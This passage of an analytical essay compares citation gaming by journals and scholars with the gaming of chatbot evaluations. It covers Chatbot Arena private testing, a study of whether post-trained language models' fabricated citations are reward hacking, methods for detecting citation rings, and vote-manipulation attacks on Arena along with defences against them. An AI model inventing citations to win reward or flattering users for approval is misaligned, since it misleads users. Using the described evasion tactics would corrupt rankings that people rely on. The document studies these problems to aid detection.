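Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit each company to a fixed number of variants at a time, such as three. Arena's rules, updated in April 2026, require neither. Companies may test several variants of an unreleased model, with no limit except the site's capacity. They receive the results privately and can withdraw a variant before its rating has stabilised.

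The rules do more to prevent a repeat of Llama 4. A company that wants a score before its model is public must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can test the public version. Arena's current rules, a later version, keep these requirements and restrict the ranking to companies' own models that are available worldwide.

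These rules should stop a company from advertising the score of a model that nobody else can use. They still allow it to release the most popular of thirty variants, which is consistent with Arena's view that the site should measure popularity with voters.

### Learning what Arena's visitors ask

Private tests also supply training data, because Arena shares the conversations. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, its share of the site's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of all the data, while 83 open-weight models received 29.7%. Arena disputes the critics' account of how it treats open models. It says that these models make up 40.9% of its official statistics and that it shows leading models more often to give visitors a better experience.

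Past conversations are useful because visitors repeat prompts. Of the prompts Cohere received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. To estimate how much such data help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of training data from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site's visitors, and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

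| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model became much better at answering the kind of question Arena users ask, but its MMLU score fell slightly. The falls were small, and the copy with the most Arena data fell less than the one with 30%, so they don't show that Arena data made the model worse in general. People who ask similar questions elsewhere might even benefit. But a buyer who took a higher Arena rank as evidence of broader knowledge would be wrong about this model.

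Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human voters. Singh and colleagues point out that its results correlate 98.6% with Arena's ranking. That is reassuring for ordinary models, but the correlation might be weaker for models trained on Arena's own questions, just as the link between hearts and helpfulness broke down under training. The experiment is good evidence that the data help models with such questions, but weaker evidence of how many places a model would gain on the site.

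### Do rewards teach models to invent citations?

References can make an answer look well supported, and few people check whether they exist. If the people or software judging answers reward references without checking them, training might teach a model to invent some. Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a pre-registered study, with its predictions and methods on record before any model answered a question.

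The study used 900 questions about American case law, scientific research and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third obscure but real ones, and a third had no correct citation. Naboulsi put them to twelve models. Three were base models, which have been trained only to continue text. The other nine were later versions of those three, from successive stages of post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Every model answered each question in four forms: on its own, with a request for at least two citations, with a reminder that admitting uncertainty is better than guessing, and with a request for a longer answer that didn't mention sources. Software and an AI judge then checked whether the cited works existed.

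The main result compares the first two forms. The table gives the estimated chance that an answer contained at least one false citation.

| | Question alone | Request for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% |

The request raised the figure by 39.5 percentage points in post-trained models and lowered it by 8.3 in base models, a difference of 47.8 points. When Naboulsi added three more models, the difference fell to 41.5 points. Post-trained models asked only for a longer answer gave a false citation about 45% of the time, so length doesn't explain the whole effect.

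The base models mostly failed to cite anything, rather than citing more carefully. One gave a citation in only 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76% for its fully trained version. A base model added later behaved like the post-trained models, and its false citations rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when it was asked for sources.

### More citations mean more chances to be wrong

The number of citations also complicates the result, because Naboulsi counted an answer as false if any of its citations was. If each citation has a 40% chance of being invented, an answer with two citations will contain an invented one 64% of the time, and an answer with three will contain one 78% of the time. A model could therefore do much worse on this measure just by citing more.

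Naboulsi found that the number of citations accounts for a good part of the effect. In the analysis of fifteen models, asking for citations multiplied the odds of a false citation 6.75 times as much in post-trained models as in base models. With the number of citations held constant, the figure fell to 2.28. The adjustment can't cleanly separate the effect of citing more from the rest, since asking for citations is what makes models cite more, but some of the effect seems to remain after it.

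The number of citations mattered even more in a second test. Naboulsi trained a simple judge that scored answers on how many citations they had and how plausible those citations looked, without checking whether they existed. It favored the post-trained model's answer over the base model's 86% of the time. When the two answers had the same number of citations, that fell to 51.6%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. The judge was rewarding quantity, much as the Journal Impact Factor (JIF) counts a reference whether or not it belongs in the paper. Because the judge learned from the models' answers and not from people's votes, the test shows what a careless judge would reward, but not what developers' reward models do.

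The evidence that training on preferences causes the false citations is even weaker. Naboulsi had predicted that they would increase most on questions about obscure works, where a model is least likely to have learned the real reference and most likely to invent one. They rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after the final stage of training on those questions, but they rose about as much on well-known works. Most of the increase was also present after the first stage of post-training, in which models learn to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences.

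Instruction-following could explain much of this. A model that has learned to follow instructions will supply two citations when asked, and may invent them if it can't produce real ones. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, which seems right. The AI judge also missed about a fifth of the false citations that Naboulsi found by hand, and nobody else checked Naboulsi's findings, so the differences between models are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

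### Scholars adapt too, but more slowly

Researchers and editors can also pursue citations without cheating. An editor can accept more review articles because they tend to attract citations, and a researcher can move to a fashionable subject where more people will cite the work. Both may believe they are serving readers. If enough of them do this, citation counts will reflect fashion more and quality less, even though every reference is honest.

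This takes years, because a researcher has to learn a new subject, write the papers and wait for others to cite them. Even the change in Italian citing behaviour, which was quick by scholarly standards, emerged over several years. Meta's chatbot, by contrast, almost quadrupled its goodbyes in one round of training. A researcher also can't publish 27 versions of a paper, see which one attracts the most citations and withdraw the rest.

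An author may leave out a pointless reference because it would embarrass them or because they care about the paper, whereas a chatbot in training has only the rewards and limits that its developer has set. Nothing discourages needless goodbyes unless one of those penalises them.

The same speed makes obvious mistakes easier to correct. OpenAI finished releasing its update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong and began withdrawing it on Monday. No university system could reverse a change in citing habits in a weekend. But OpenAI acted quickly because the flattery was easy to notice. A slight loss of accuracy in answers that people enjoyed reading could last much longer, because users' approval would not reveal it.

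The citation record probably understates the risk that AI feedback will degrade even when everyone keeps to the rules. Honest approval becomes less reliable the harder a developer trains for it, though it doesn't become worthless. At the lower weight, Meta gained some hearts with only a small loss of helpfulness.

### What would settle the question

Meta's experiment could be extended to find the point at which approval stops being useful. A developer could train a series of chatbots, each with more weight on hearts or thumbs-up than the last, assign users to them at random, and measure results that don't depend on immediate approval. For practical tasks, the developer could check whether the user's problem was solved, or have experts rate the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. For companionship, the developer could ask users a month later whether the conversations had helped.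 If these results improved along with approval at every weight, the worry would be exaggerated. If they began to worsen while approval kept rising, the developer would know roughly how much weight is too much.

Arena already has the records to test the effect of selection. An independent team could compare each company's winning private variant with its other variants on problems that have checkable answers. If the variants with the most votes also solved the most problems, Arena would be right that private testing helps companies find better models. If they solved no more than the rest, companies would mainly be selecting for style. The team could also compare each winner's private score with its score from later votes alone to show how much of its lead was luck.

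As Naboulsi says, finding out why models invent citations requires an experiment that changes the reward. Researchers could train three copies of a model that has already learned to follow instructions. They would reward the first for every citation, the second only for citations that exist, and the third for neither. If the first copy invented many more citations than the third, the reward would be the cause. If all three invented them at the same rate when asked for sources, obedience would be the better explanation. The researchers should report both the share of citations that are false and the share of answers containing a false citation, so that a model that merely cites more doesn't appear less honest.

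## Can manipulation be detected from the record?

A citation that an editor demanded looks the same in a database as one that the author chose. A false vote on Arena also looks like an honest one, with a prompt, two answers and a winner. Investigators therefore can't search for false endorsements directly. They have to estimate how honest people would have behaved, look for large departures from that estimate, and check whether each departure has an innocent cause.

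### How CIDRE searches for unusual groups of journals

The best-known open method for journals is CIDRE, short for "citation donors and recipients". Kojaku and colleagues used this computer search to find 159 unusual groups that had never been suspended. They ran it on citations among 48,821 journals, one year at a time, in six steps.

1. Count the citations from each journal to every other journal's papers of the previous two years, the window for the Journal Impact Factor (JIF).
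2. Estimate how many citations to expect between each pair. The software first sorts journals into blocks that roughly match research fields, then applies the formula below.
3. Mark a pair as excessive if the actual number is too high to be chance and more than half of the first journal's citations to the second, whatever their age, fall within the two-year window.
4. Give every journal a donor score, the share of its outgoing citations that go to other journals in the group through excessive pairs, and a recipient score, the same share of its incoming citations.
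5. Remove every journal whose scores are both below 0.15, recalculate the rest, and repeat until no more drop out.
6. Split the remaining journals into linked groups and keep those with at least 50 citations between members.

Expected citations from A to B = citations from A's block to B's block × A's share of all citations its block makes × B's share of all citations its block receives

Suppose journals A and B belong to a field whose journals cite one another 50,000 times. If A makes 2% of those citations and B receives 1%, the expected number of citations from A to B is 50,000 × 0.02 × 0.01, or 10. Sixty would then be far too many to attribute to chance. If A made six times as many citations, however, the formula would predict 60.

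Kojaku and colleagues set CIDRE's threshold at 0.15 because every recipient journal that Clarivate had suspended for stacking got at least 15% of its citations from donor journals. At that threshold, CIDRE found 12 of the 22 groups that Clarivate suspended, ten of them before the suspension. Standard methods for finding clusters in a network matched none of the 22, because journals in the same field form clusters anyway.

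The groups that CIDRE missed had far fewer citations in the database. In one case, the citations came from two papers that had since been retracted and were missing from the data. CIDRE found the group once the researchers put the papers back. Retracting a manipulative paper can therefore hide the evidence from later investigators.

### Innocent patterns and doubtful ones

Some of the new groups had a harmless explanation. In 2016, the *Keats-Shelley Journal* cited seven literary journals 119 times, and their journal impact factors would have been at least 57% lower without those citations. All of them came from the *Keats-Shelley Journal*'s annual bibliography, a 42-page article with 40 pages of references.

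Another case is harder to judge. Two surgical journals required authors to cite a guideline, published in a third journal, on writing case reports. In 2019 the requirement produced 483 citations, without which the third journal's JIF would have been 20% lower. The guideline's author was an editor of the third journal and of one of the two that required the citation. A new version of the guideline entered the JIF's two-year window just as the old one left it. But guidelines need updating, and authors who follow one should cite it, so we can't tell from the citations alone whether anyone was thinking of the JIF.

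The circumstantial evidence was stronger for two mathematics journals with the same chief editor. In 2019, 52 papers in one cited recent papers in the other. Those papers had 126 authors, 107 of whom had never cited the second journal before. Even so, Kojaku and colleagues say that CIDRE should support expert judgement rather than make decisions automatically.

### Why CIDRE missed fifteen named pairs

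Mohasel Arjomandi repeated the search in 2026 on OpenCitations, a public database with 1.96 billion citations. Clarivate had named the donor and recipient journals in some stacking cases from 2018 to 2023. CIDRE found none of the 15 cases in which both journals could be matched to the database.

Missing data caused some failures, but CIDRE also missed two pairs that the database covered well. In one, 99.5% of the citations from the large journal *Optik* to the *Ukrainian Journal of Physical Optics* fell within the two-year window, and CIDRE correctly marked the pair as excessive.

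The Ukrainian journal's recipient score was 0.83, more than five times the threshold of 0.15. *Optik*'s donor score was only 0.057, because a large journal can supply most of a small journal's citations with a small part of its own. If *Optik* had made 10,000 citations, 570 would have produced that score. CIDRE removed *Optik* because neither of its scores reached the threshold. With its donor gone, the Ukrainian journal's recipient score fell to zero, and CIDRE removed that journal too.

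The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold for donors, but this links many unrelated journals through the large ones.

| Donor threshold | Journals in the largest group |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 28 |
| 0.10 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 163 |
| 0.02 | 656 |
| 0.01 | 3,056 |

*Optik* and the Ukrainian journal both remain at the 0.05 setting, but in a group with eleven other journals. None of the 15 pairs counted as found at any of these settings.

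CIDRE still works on small journals. In the 2015 data, it identified a group containing only *Applied Clinical Informatics* and *Methods of Information in Medicine*. It fails when a large journal sends citations to a small one, which is the arrangement Clarivate reports most often. The earlier score of 12 out of 22 is therefore a poor guide to how well CIDRE would do now.

### Looking only at the recipient

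Mohasel Arjomandi then dropped the groups and kept the rest of the method. The new rule flags any journal that receives at least 15% of its citations, and at least 50 in all, through excessive pairs. It flagged journals on Clarivate's stacking lists 6 to 14 times as often as journals in general. The range is wide partly because the software sorts journals into slightly different blocks each time it runs. The strictest version, which counts only flags that appeared in all seven runs, flagged 9 of 28 listed journals and 2.3% of all journals.

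Part of this success reflects size, since a very small journal can't receive 50 excessive citations. But the listed journals were still five to seven times as likely to be flagged as other journals of similar size. A much simpler rule flags a journal if one other journal supplies at least 15% of its citations and at least 50 in all. That rule caught 7 of the 28, while the new rule caught 10 in the comparable run, and a difference of three could easily be chance.

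The new rule sometimes gave an early warning. It flagged the journal *Granular Computing* every year from 2016 to 2020, and Clarivate listed it in 2023. But Mohasel Arjomandi designed the rule after studying *Optik* and the other well-covered failure, so later listings are a fairer test than earlier ones, even with those two cases left out. Mohasel Arjomandi fixed the set of flagged journals before looking at Clarivate's lists for 2024 and 2025. The rule had flagged one of the six newly listed journals that the test could cover. Flagging 2.3% of journals at random would catch at least one of six about 13% of the time, so the result is not statistically significant.

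Gaps in the public data limit any method of this kind. Some publishers don't deposit their reference lists, and several of the donor journals in Clarivate's cases have none in the public data. An outsider can't clear a journal just because its public data look normal. The data can also raise false alarms. Records of biodiversity downloads cite the sources of the data, and counting those citations would have given the taxonomy journal *Zootaxa* a JIF of more than 600 in 2020.

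In flagged pairs, the median citing paper cited the recipient about twice, compared with 1.3 times in similar pairs, and its title had less in common with the titles of the papers it cited. The excess generally came from many papers that each cited the recipient a little too often. That would be more consistent with authors padding their reference lists than with one very long review article, though it doesn't show why the authors added the citations.

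### Reference lists that favour one person

Searches for individual manipulators use the same logic. Wren and Georgescu (2022), in *Detecting anomalous referencing patterns in PubMed papers*, studied 20,803 active biomedical authors, each with at least 100 papers. They ignored self-citations and looked at how unevenly other people's papers cited each author. Someone who coerces authors into citing them has few chances to do it, and so has reason to ask for many citations each time.

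The measure is the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. Suppose 50 papers cite an author 100 times in total. If each paper cites the author twice, the index is 0. If 49 papers cite the author once and the other cites the author 51 times, the index is 0.49.

Between 81 and 231 authors, or 0.4% to 1.1%, had an index too high to fit the normal pattern, depending on how strict the test was. Wren and Georgescu also estimate that about 16% of authors may have manipulated reference lists at least once. They assumed that scores would be spread symmetrically if everyone were honest, and treated the surplus of high scores as possible manipulation. This estimate has much weaker support, because honest habits could also produce a surplus. When Wren and Georgescu left out papers with more than 150 references, most of the highest-ranked authors barely changed rank, but one fell 788 places.

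There is no list of known offenders to check the method against, but one flagged case was later confirmed. Sixty papers by other people each contained at least 17 citations to the second-ranked author's work. Wren and Georgescu found an online review report that asked for 147 citations, most of them to this author. They contacted the *Journal of Theoretical Biology*, where he was an editor, and its investigation found that he had made coercive requests. The public record was enough to identify him as a suspect, but the journal had to examine his conduct as an editor to confirm the coercion.

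*Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals* (2026) describes other warning signs, including how few people supply half of a researcher's citations, and the researcher's total citations divided by the square of the h-index. An h-index of 20 requires at least 400 citations, so this ratio can't fall below 1. A ratio close to 1 means that hardly any citations went to papers that already had enough to count toward the h-index, as we would expect from the targeted self-citation Hirsch warned about.

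Citation sellers can leave cruder traces. Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Citation Farming on ResearchGate*, collected 2,988 papers that five suspicious accounts had uploaded to the academic networking site. They found 240 groups of papers with identical reference lists. Papers in these groups supplied 224 of one researcher's 436 citations. It is hard to think of an honest reason for so many identical lists, but Erdoğan and colleagues note that being cited in one doesn't prove involvement. Sellers may add bystanders to make the lists look natural.

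Machine learning might find subtler patterns, but it needs examples to learn from. In *Deep Graph Learning for Anomalous Citation Detection*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2022) built a detector that uses the papers' content, the reason for each citation and the connections between authors. It beat rival methods by up to 37%, but they tested it on simulated anomalies because they had no large collection of confirmed cases. The result shows that the detector can find the kind of false citation its designers simulated.

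### Tests for dishonest voters

Arena's developers compare each voter's choices with those of everyone who has judged the same models before. Suppose 90% of past voters preferred model A to model B. One vote for B means little, but siding with a 10% minority ten times in a row would happen by chance only about once in ten billion tries. The test that Chiang and colleagues describe adds up how surprising each of a visitor's votes is. It checks the total at five random moments, so that a cheat can't prepare by voting normally just before a check. *SciArena* (2025), which presents a voting site for AI answers about scientific literature, uses the same test.

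In a trial on 25 anomalous users and 25 normal ones, the test's stricter setting caught 13 of the anomalous users and wrongly flagged one normal user. The anomalous users had typed "hi" a hundred times or entered gibberish, which is much easier to notice than a careful attempt to help one model. The test missed people who behaved oddly only some of the time.

Huang and colleagues simulated attackers trying to promote a model. A similar test caught attackers who voted at random in battles without that model, but it missed those who followed Arena's public ranking in such battles, because their votes looked like everyone else's. Arena could publish slightly wrong scores and look for voters who follow the errors. This worked in the simulation, but adding more noise to the scores made the published ranking less accurate. The researchers also concede that a well-funded attacker could hire real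 people, whose votes would be close to impossible to detect.

Min and colleagues tested three defences on past votes, and each was only partly effective. Blocking people who repeatedly gave the same response removed 80% of the gain from a crude attack. A test for unusual voters worked well at first, but caught only about 20% of attackers once they mixed in some ordinary votes. Discarding votes that contradicted the existing ratings reduced the attackers' gain, but the best strategies still raised a model by six or seven places.

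That last defence could also damage an honest ranking. If 75% of people prefer model A to model B, a filter that deletes every vote against a clear favourite will also delete the honest votes of the other 25%, and A will appear to win every vote against B.

Arena also screens for bots, but *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) reports that these checks failed in a test on the live site that October. By January 2025 the site was adding more protections, including logins. Nobody outside the company has published a measurement of how well the current protections work.

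Some manipulation involves no false votes. Fleisig and colleagues simulated supporters who asked questions only in a language that suited their model and then voted honestly. One model rose 15 places on Hungarian prompts. An operator might notice a sudden increase in Hungarian prompts, but choosing prompts by how much creativity or mathematics they involved worked almost as well and would be harder to spot. A test for dishonest votes would not detect this kind of manipulation, because other people would have voted the same way on the same answers.

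### Stating how much fraud a result could survive

In *Certified Corruption Budgets*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) propose that a site publish each comparison with a number attached, in the form "A leads B unless more than 500 of these votes were forged". The site would not need to know which votes were false, or whether any were.

The number of forged votes that the claim can withstand grows with the leader's margin and the total number of votes. If A wins 55% of its battles against B, each new vote eventually adds almost 0.1 to that number, so 10,000 votes would protect the claim against somewhat fewer than 1,000 forgeries. The claim can withstand only about half as many if an attacker can change existing votes.

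When Khosravi and Huo applied the method to 1.8 million Arena votes, a clear lead between two models could withstand about 2,000 forged votes. But when they made claims about every pair of models at once, they could not conclude from the votes that GPT-4o ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even with no forgeries. The method is therefore most useful for warning readers not to trust a narrow lead. It doesn't cover honest votes on carefully chosen prompts, since those votes are neither forged nor altered.

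### Who can inspect the record

References are public, carry their authors' names and remain available for decades, so anyone can try a new detection method on an old citation ring. But outsiders can't examine the database Clarivate uses for its decisions, and Clarivate has not published its exact method. The letters in which editors and reviewers ask for citations are mostly private too.

Arena can see what a visitor typed, which network address the votes came from and how quickly they arrived, none of which a citation database contains. A sudden burst of votes from one address is much easier to interpret than a long reference list. Outsiders see far less and cannot fully recount the main text ranking. It has more than five million votes, while the public file that Khosravi and Huo describe has nearly two million. The public also had no way to check the operators' claim that they could discard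 the bettor's votes.

Even Arena has very little data on most of its voters. Wren and Georgescu could study authors with at least 100 papers each, whereas Arena's visitors had cast fewer than three votes each on average by early 2024, too few to reveal a habit. Fleisig and colleagues suggest requiring voters to log in and prove who they are, so that one person can't pose as many. They warn that an attack would still be hard to detect if a group of people shared the work.

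### Why most alarms can be false

In Arena's trial, 13 of the 14 people the test flagged were anomalous. But half the people in the trial were anomalous, and manipulators are probably much rarer among real voters. The test flagged 52% of the anomalous people and 4% of the others. At those rates, if 1% of 10,000 voters were manipulators, it would flag 52 manipulators and 396 honest voters.

| | Voters | Flagged |
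|---|---|---|
| Manipulators | 100 | 52 |
| Honest voters | 9,900 | 396 |
| Total | 10,000 | 448 |

Only 52 of the 448 flagged voters, or about 12%, would be manipulators. One false alarm among 25 people is too little evidence to establish the 4% false-alarm rate. If the rate were actually 0.5%, about half of the flagged voters would be manipulators.

Journals present the same difficulty. Mohasel Arjomandi's strictest rule flagged about 680 journals over nine years, including the nine on Clarivate's stacking lists. Some of the others may be manipulators that Clarivate missed, so nobody knows how many of the flags are wrong. In a random sample of 196 flagged journal pairs, 28% had at least one independent warning sign, most often a shared publisher, compared with 6% of similar unflagged pairs. This suggests that the flags are informative, but a shared publisher does not prove misconduct.

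Falsely accusing a journal or a scholar of manipulation can damage a career, but Arena can ignore an honest visitor's votes without harming that person. The ranking could still become less accurate if the test mostly discarded votes from people with unusual needs or tastes, because Arena is trying to measure their preferences too.

### What would settle the question

The simplest test for citations is to keep comparing fixed predictions with Clarivate's new lists. If the recipient rule kept catching one newly listed journal in six, it would have caught three after 18 listings, and the probability of catching at least that many by chance would be below 1%. Reaching 18 listings would take another four years at the recent rate of about three usable cases a year.

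The method and Clarivate could agree and both be wrong about manipulation. To check, researchers could give experts a mix of flagged and ordinary journal pairs without saying which were which. The experts would read the sentences around each citation and judge whether the paper needed it. If flagged pairs contained many more needless citations, the method would be detecting more than close-knit specialties. Journals could help by releasing reviewers' reports and editors' letters for the same papers, with names removed, to show which citations reviewers or editors had requested.

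Any trial that plants false votes on Arena should also include honest volunteers, some with unusual tastes or questions in less common languages, to measure how often the site wrongly rejects honest voters. The attackers should include a group of real people who each cast only a few votes, because the published methods seem least able to catch them. An independent auditor with access to all the votes could then publish how many attackers the site missed and how many honest voters it rejected, without revealing the details of the tests.

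## Do penalties and new counting rules work?

An organisation that finds suspicious endorsements can punish whoever benefited, or change how it counts endorsements so that the same trick is less effective. Clarivate has tried both with citations, for long enough that some of the side effects are known.

### How Clarivate withholds an impact factor

When Clarivate publishes its Journal Citation Reports each June, it leaves out the Journal Impact Factor (JIF) of any journal whose citations it considers badly distorted. It publishes two percentages for each case. For self-citation, they are the share of the JIF numerator that comes from the journal itself and how far those citations shift its rank. For stacking, they are the share of the recipient journal's numerator that comes from the donor journal and the share of the donor's citations to the recipient that fall within the two-year JIF window.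 The table gives examples from Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025).

| Journal | Source of the citations | Share of JIF numerator | Second published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Media Education* | Itself | 92% | 35% shift in rank |
| *Russian Journal of Physical Chemistry B* | Itself | 79% | 40% shift in rank |
| *Lobachevskii Journal of Mathematics* | Itself | 49% | 35% shift in rank |
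| *Asian Journal of Agriculture and Biology* | *Genetic Resources and Crop Evolution* | 31% | 83% within the window |
| *Chemical Methodologies* | *Applied Organometallic Chemistry* | 17% | 87% within the window |

A journal impact factor of 2.0 would fall to 0.16 without 92% of its citations, but only to 1.66 without 17% of them. Clarivate therefore acts against citation stacking at a much smaller distortion than it does against self-citation. This is reasonable because a specialist journal has more innocent reasons to cite itself than to depend on one other journal for citations.

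Clarivate keeps its exact thresholds for suppressing journals secret. Mohasel Arjomandi ranked 85 cases of journals suppressed for self-citation against all other journals of the same year. Fifty-nine were in the top 5% by self-citation share but only nine were in the top 1%, so Clarivate must also consider other factors, such as how self-citation affects a journal's rank. The Scholarly Kitchen (2017) complained that the thresholds were so high that a journal could multiply its JIF by five, rise from tenth place to first and still avoid suppression.

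A suppressed journal loses its JIF, its five-year impact factor and its Immediacy Index, which counts citations in the year of publication. It stays in the Web of Science database, at least at first. It also keeps a profile with the Journal Citation Indicator, another citation-based measure, according to the Clarivate training presentation *Sesión D5* (Delgado, 2026).

In 2018, suppression lasted one year (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2018). Clarivate now says it will restore a journal's metrics in a future release once the unusual pattern is resolved. It also reviews every suppressed journal and may drop it from Web of Science, which is a harsher penalty because Clarivate then stops indexing the journal's new papers.

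### Penalties without a finding of guilt

Clarivate does not accuse suppressed journals of misconduct, and publishers can appeal. In Retraction Watch's *The positive case for suppression* (2020), the editor-in-chief of Web of Science wrote that two appeals had succeeded that year because the publishers supplied data explaining the pattern.

In a stacking case, both the journal that gives the citations and the one that receives them can lose their JIFs, even if the recipient denies arranging the citations. The head of the company that publishes *Chemical Methodologies* told Retraction Watch (2025) that the decision to remove the journal's JIF was "very wrong and dangerous". He attributed the citations to an overlap in subject matter and denied any ties to the other journal or its publisher, Wiley. Wiley said it had found no integrity problems in its own investigation and had appealed.

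A reader of that story, Alexander Magazinov, then posted a letter he said he had sent a year earlier. In it, he asked how one person had received at least 809 citations from six articles in Wiley's journal. If his count is right, the journal had a serious problem, but the problem benefited a researcher and might have been unrelated to *Chemical Methodologies*.

Punishing recipients also creates a risk of sabotage, since anyone who can place citations in one journal could try to make another look guilty. Leaving the suspicious citations out of the recipient's JIF would be fairer to a journal framed this way, but it would do little to deter real cheats, who at worst would get the JIF they would have had without cheating.

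### How much does suppression deter?

Few journals lose their JIFs. The table combines the counts from Retraction Watch (2024), the 2025 list and Delgado's presentation.

| Release | Journals suppressed |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 33, for self-citation |
| 2021 | 10 |
| 2022 | 3 |
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 17 |
| 2025 | 20 |
| 2026 | 8 |

The eight journals in 2026 were about one in 2,800 of those covered. These numbers don't measure manipulation very well. Clarivate attributed much of the increase in 2024 to adding 7,200 journals, and the fall in 2026 could mean that fewer editors cheated or that more avoided the thresholds.

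A small chance of punishment can deter people if the penalty is severe. In the earlier example of a three-journal ring, each member raised its JIF from 1.5 to 1.9. If being caught meant having no JIF for a year, an editor who cared only about the average result would gain by cheating as long as the chance of being caught was below 0.4 ÷ 1.9, or 21%. A much smaller chance would deter an editor who might also lose their job, as Mauricio Rocha-e-Silva did in Brazil.

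A journal that loses its JIF probably also receives fewer submissions. *Factors Affecting Journal Submission Numbers* used ten years of data from more than a thousand journals and found that changes in JIF correlated with later changes in submissions. This suggests that authors respond to JIF, although a declining journal could lose both citations and authors for other reasons.

The best evidence that suppression changes behaviour is The Scholarly Kitchen's finding that most reinstated journals still had low self-citation rates one to three years later. But suppression follows an extreme year, and an extreme rate will often fall somewhat without any penalty. The comparison also covers only self-citation, so it would miss an editor who had switched to trading citations with another journal. Some journals have been suppressed repeatedly, and Salim Moussa published a study of them in 2022.

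### Removing names from the highly cited list

Clarivate also excludes some candidates from its annual list of Highly Cited Researchers. It excluded about 300 in 2021 (4.5%) and about 2,000 in 2024 (23%). In 2025 it excluded 2,400, including 432 for publishing implausibly many papers, according to Retraction Watch. Only 60% of the researchers on the 2024 list returned in 2025, compared with about 70% in a typical year.

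Clarivate was applying its checks more widely as exclusions rose, so gaming may not have grown as quickly as exclusions did. The rise is not evidence of deterrence either, because it doesn't show whether excluded researchers, or others who feared exclusion, changed how they cited.

The newer checks may work better than a simple ban on self-citation. According to Clarivate's *Highly Cited Researchers 2026* (2026), getting more than half of one's citations from co-authors suggests narrow influence. Co-authors can't get around this check by citing one another, although strangers who sell citations still can. Clarivate also removes highly cited papers by people it excluded in earlier years, which makes room for others because only the top 1% of papers in a field and year can count.

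Strict limits can also exclude honest people. In 2026 Clarivate began setting its limit on the number of papers by field, which let in more researchers from clinical medicine, where people typically publish more. Clarivate says that exceeding the limit means a researcher has an unusual record, not that they did anything wrong.

### Did journals move from self-citation to stacking?

If Clarivate watches self-citation closely, an editor has a reason to get citations from another journal instead. Heneberg's *From Excessive Journal Self-Cites to Citation Stacking* (2016) is often cited for this kind of displacement. He studied three Romanian physics journals, all from the same publisher, whose JIFs rose steeply between 2009 and 2014. The self-citation shares below are calculated from his figures for each JIF with and without self-citations.

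| Journal | JIF, 2009 | JIF, 2014 | Self-citation share, 2009 | Self-citation share, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proceedings of the Romanian Academy, Series A* | 0.088 | 1.658 | 50% | 14% |
| *Romanian Journal of Physics* | 0.279 | 0.924 | 27% | 34% |
| *Romanian Reports in Physics* | 0.458 | 1.517 | 17% | 22% |

In 2014, 56% to 65% of the citations to each journal's papers from the previous year came from the three journals themselves. For papers four years old, the share was only 8% to 24%. A journal's citations to itself normally fade faster than citations from outside, but not usually this fast. In the first year outside the journal impact factor window, the group's citations to the *Proceedings* dropped by 84%, compared with 35% for self-citations at leading multidisciplinary journals.

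This is good evidence that the group's citations were concentrated where they would raise the JIF, but weak evidence that the journals switched methods. Only the *Proceedings* relied less on self-citation in 2014 than in 2009, and its 2009 figure is probably based on fewer than ten citations. Heneberg also measured citations among the three journals only for 2014, so his data can't show whether these citations increased when Clarivate's predecessor began to monitor self-citation.

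Honest growth may also explain part of the rise. Without the group's citations, the JIF of the *Proceedings* would still have been about 0.7 in 2014, eight times its total JIF in 2009.

The Brazilian ring is better evidence of displacement, because each of its articles avoided citing the journal that published it. The latest suppression lists support displacement less well. Stacking accounted for four of the 20 suppressions in 2025 and, judging by Mohasel Arjomandi's count of new listings, at least four of the eight in 2026. Its share grew mainly because there were fewer self-citation cases, and the number of stacking cases did not clearly rise.

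### Leaving citations out of the count

Clarivate could avoid judging individual journals by excluding all self-citations from the JIF. The journal in the earlier example that cited itself 40 times would gain nothing, but the JIF of each journal in the three-journal ring would still rise to 1.9. The change would stop the easiest form of manipulation but make rings more attractive by comparison. It would also lower the JIFs of specialist journals that don't manipulate their citations.

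John Ioannidis, who studies research methods at Stanford, avoids some of this problem by publishing several figures side by side. The August update of his public database of top-cited scientists (Ioannidis, 2026) gives each person's citation measures with and without self-citations. It also divides each person's citations by the number of papers that cite them. Someone who receives 300 citations from 20 papers has a ratio of 15, which might prompt a hiring committee to look at those papers. Ioannidis warns that some websites treat a place in the database as proof of excellence, so publishing more detail does not guarantee that people will read it.

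Since the 2025 release, Clarivate has also excluded citations to and from retracted papers (Information Today, *Clarivate will stop counting citations to retracted articles in JIF*, 2025). Clarivate said the change affected 1% of journals in its first year. Citations that a paper received before its retraction still count, so the rule doesn't prevent manipulation that succeeds before anyone notices it. For example, the articles that raised the 2010 JIF of *Cell Transplantation* weren't retracted until 2012, about a year after that JIF was published.

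The rule may also give editors who are reluctant to admit mistakes another reason not to retract papers, because retracted papers stay in the denominator. Suppose a journal has 150 articles and 300 citations, and retracts 30 articles that account for 120 of those citations. Its JIF falls from 2.0 to 180 ÷ 150, or 1.2. If the retracted articles were also removed from the denominator, the JIF would be 180 ÷ 120, or 1.5. The research-integrity specialist Reese Richardson made this objection to Retraction Watch, but also wondered how many journals would see a substantial fall.

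### Hiring without the impact factor

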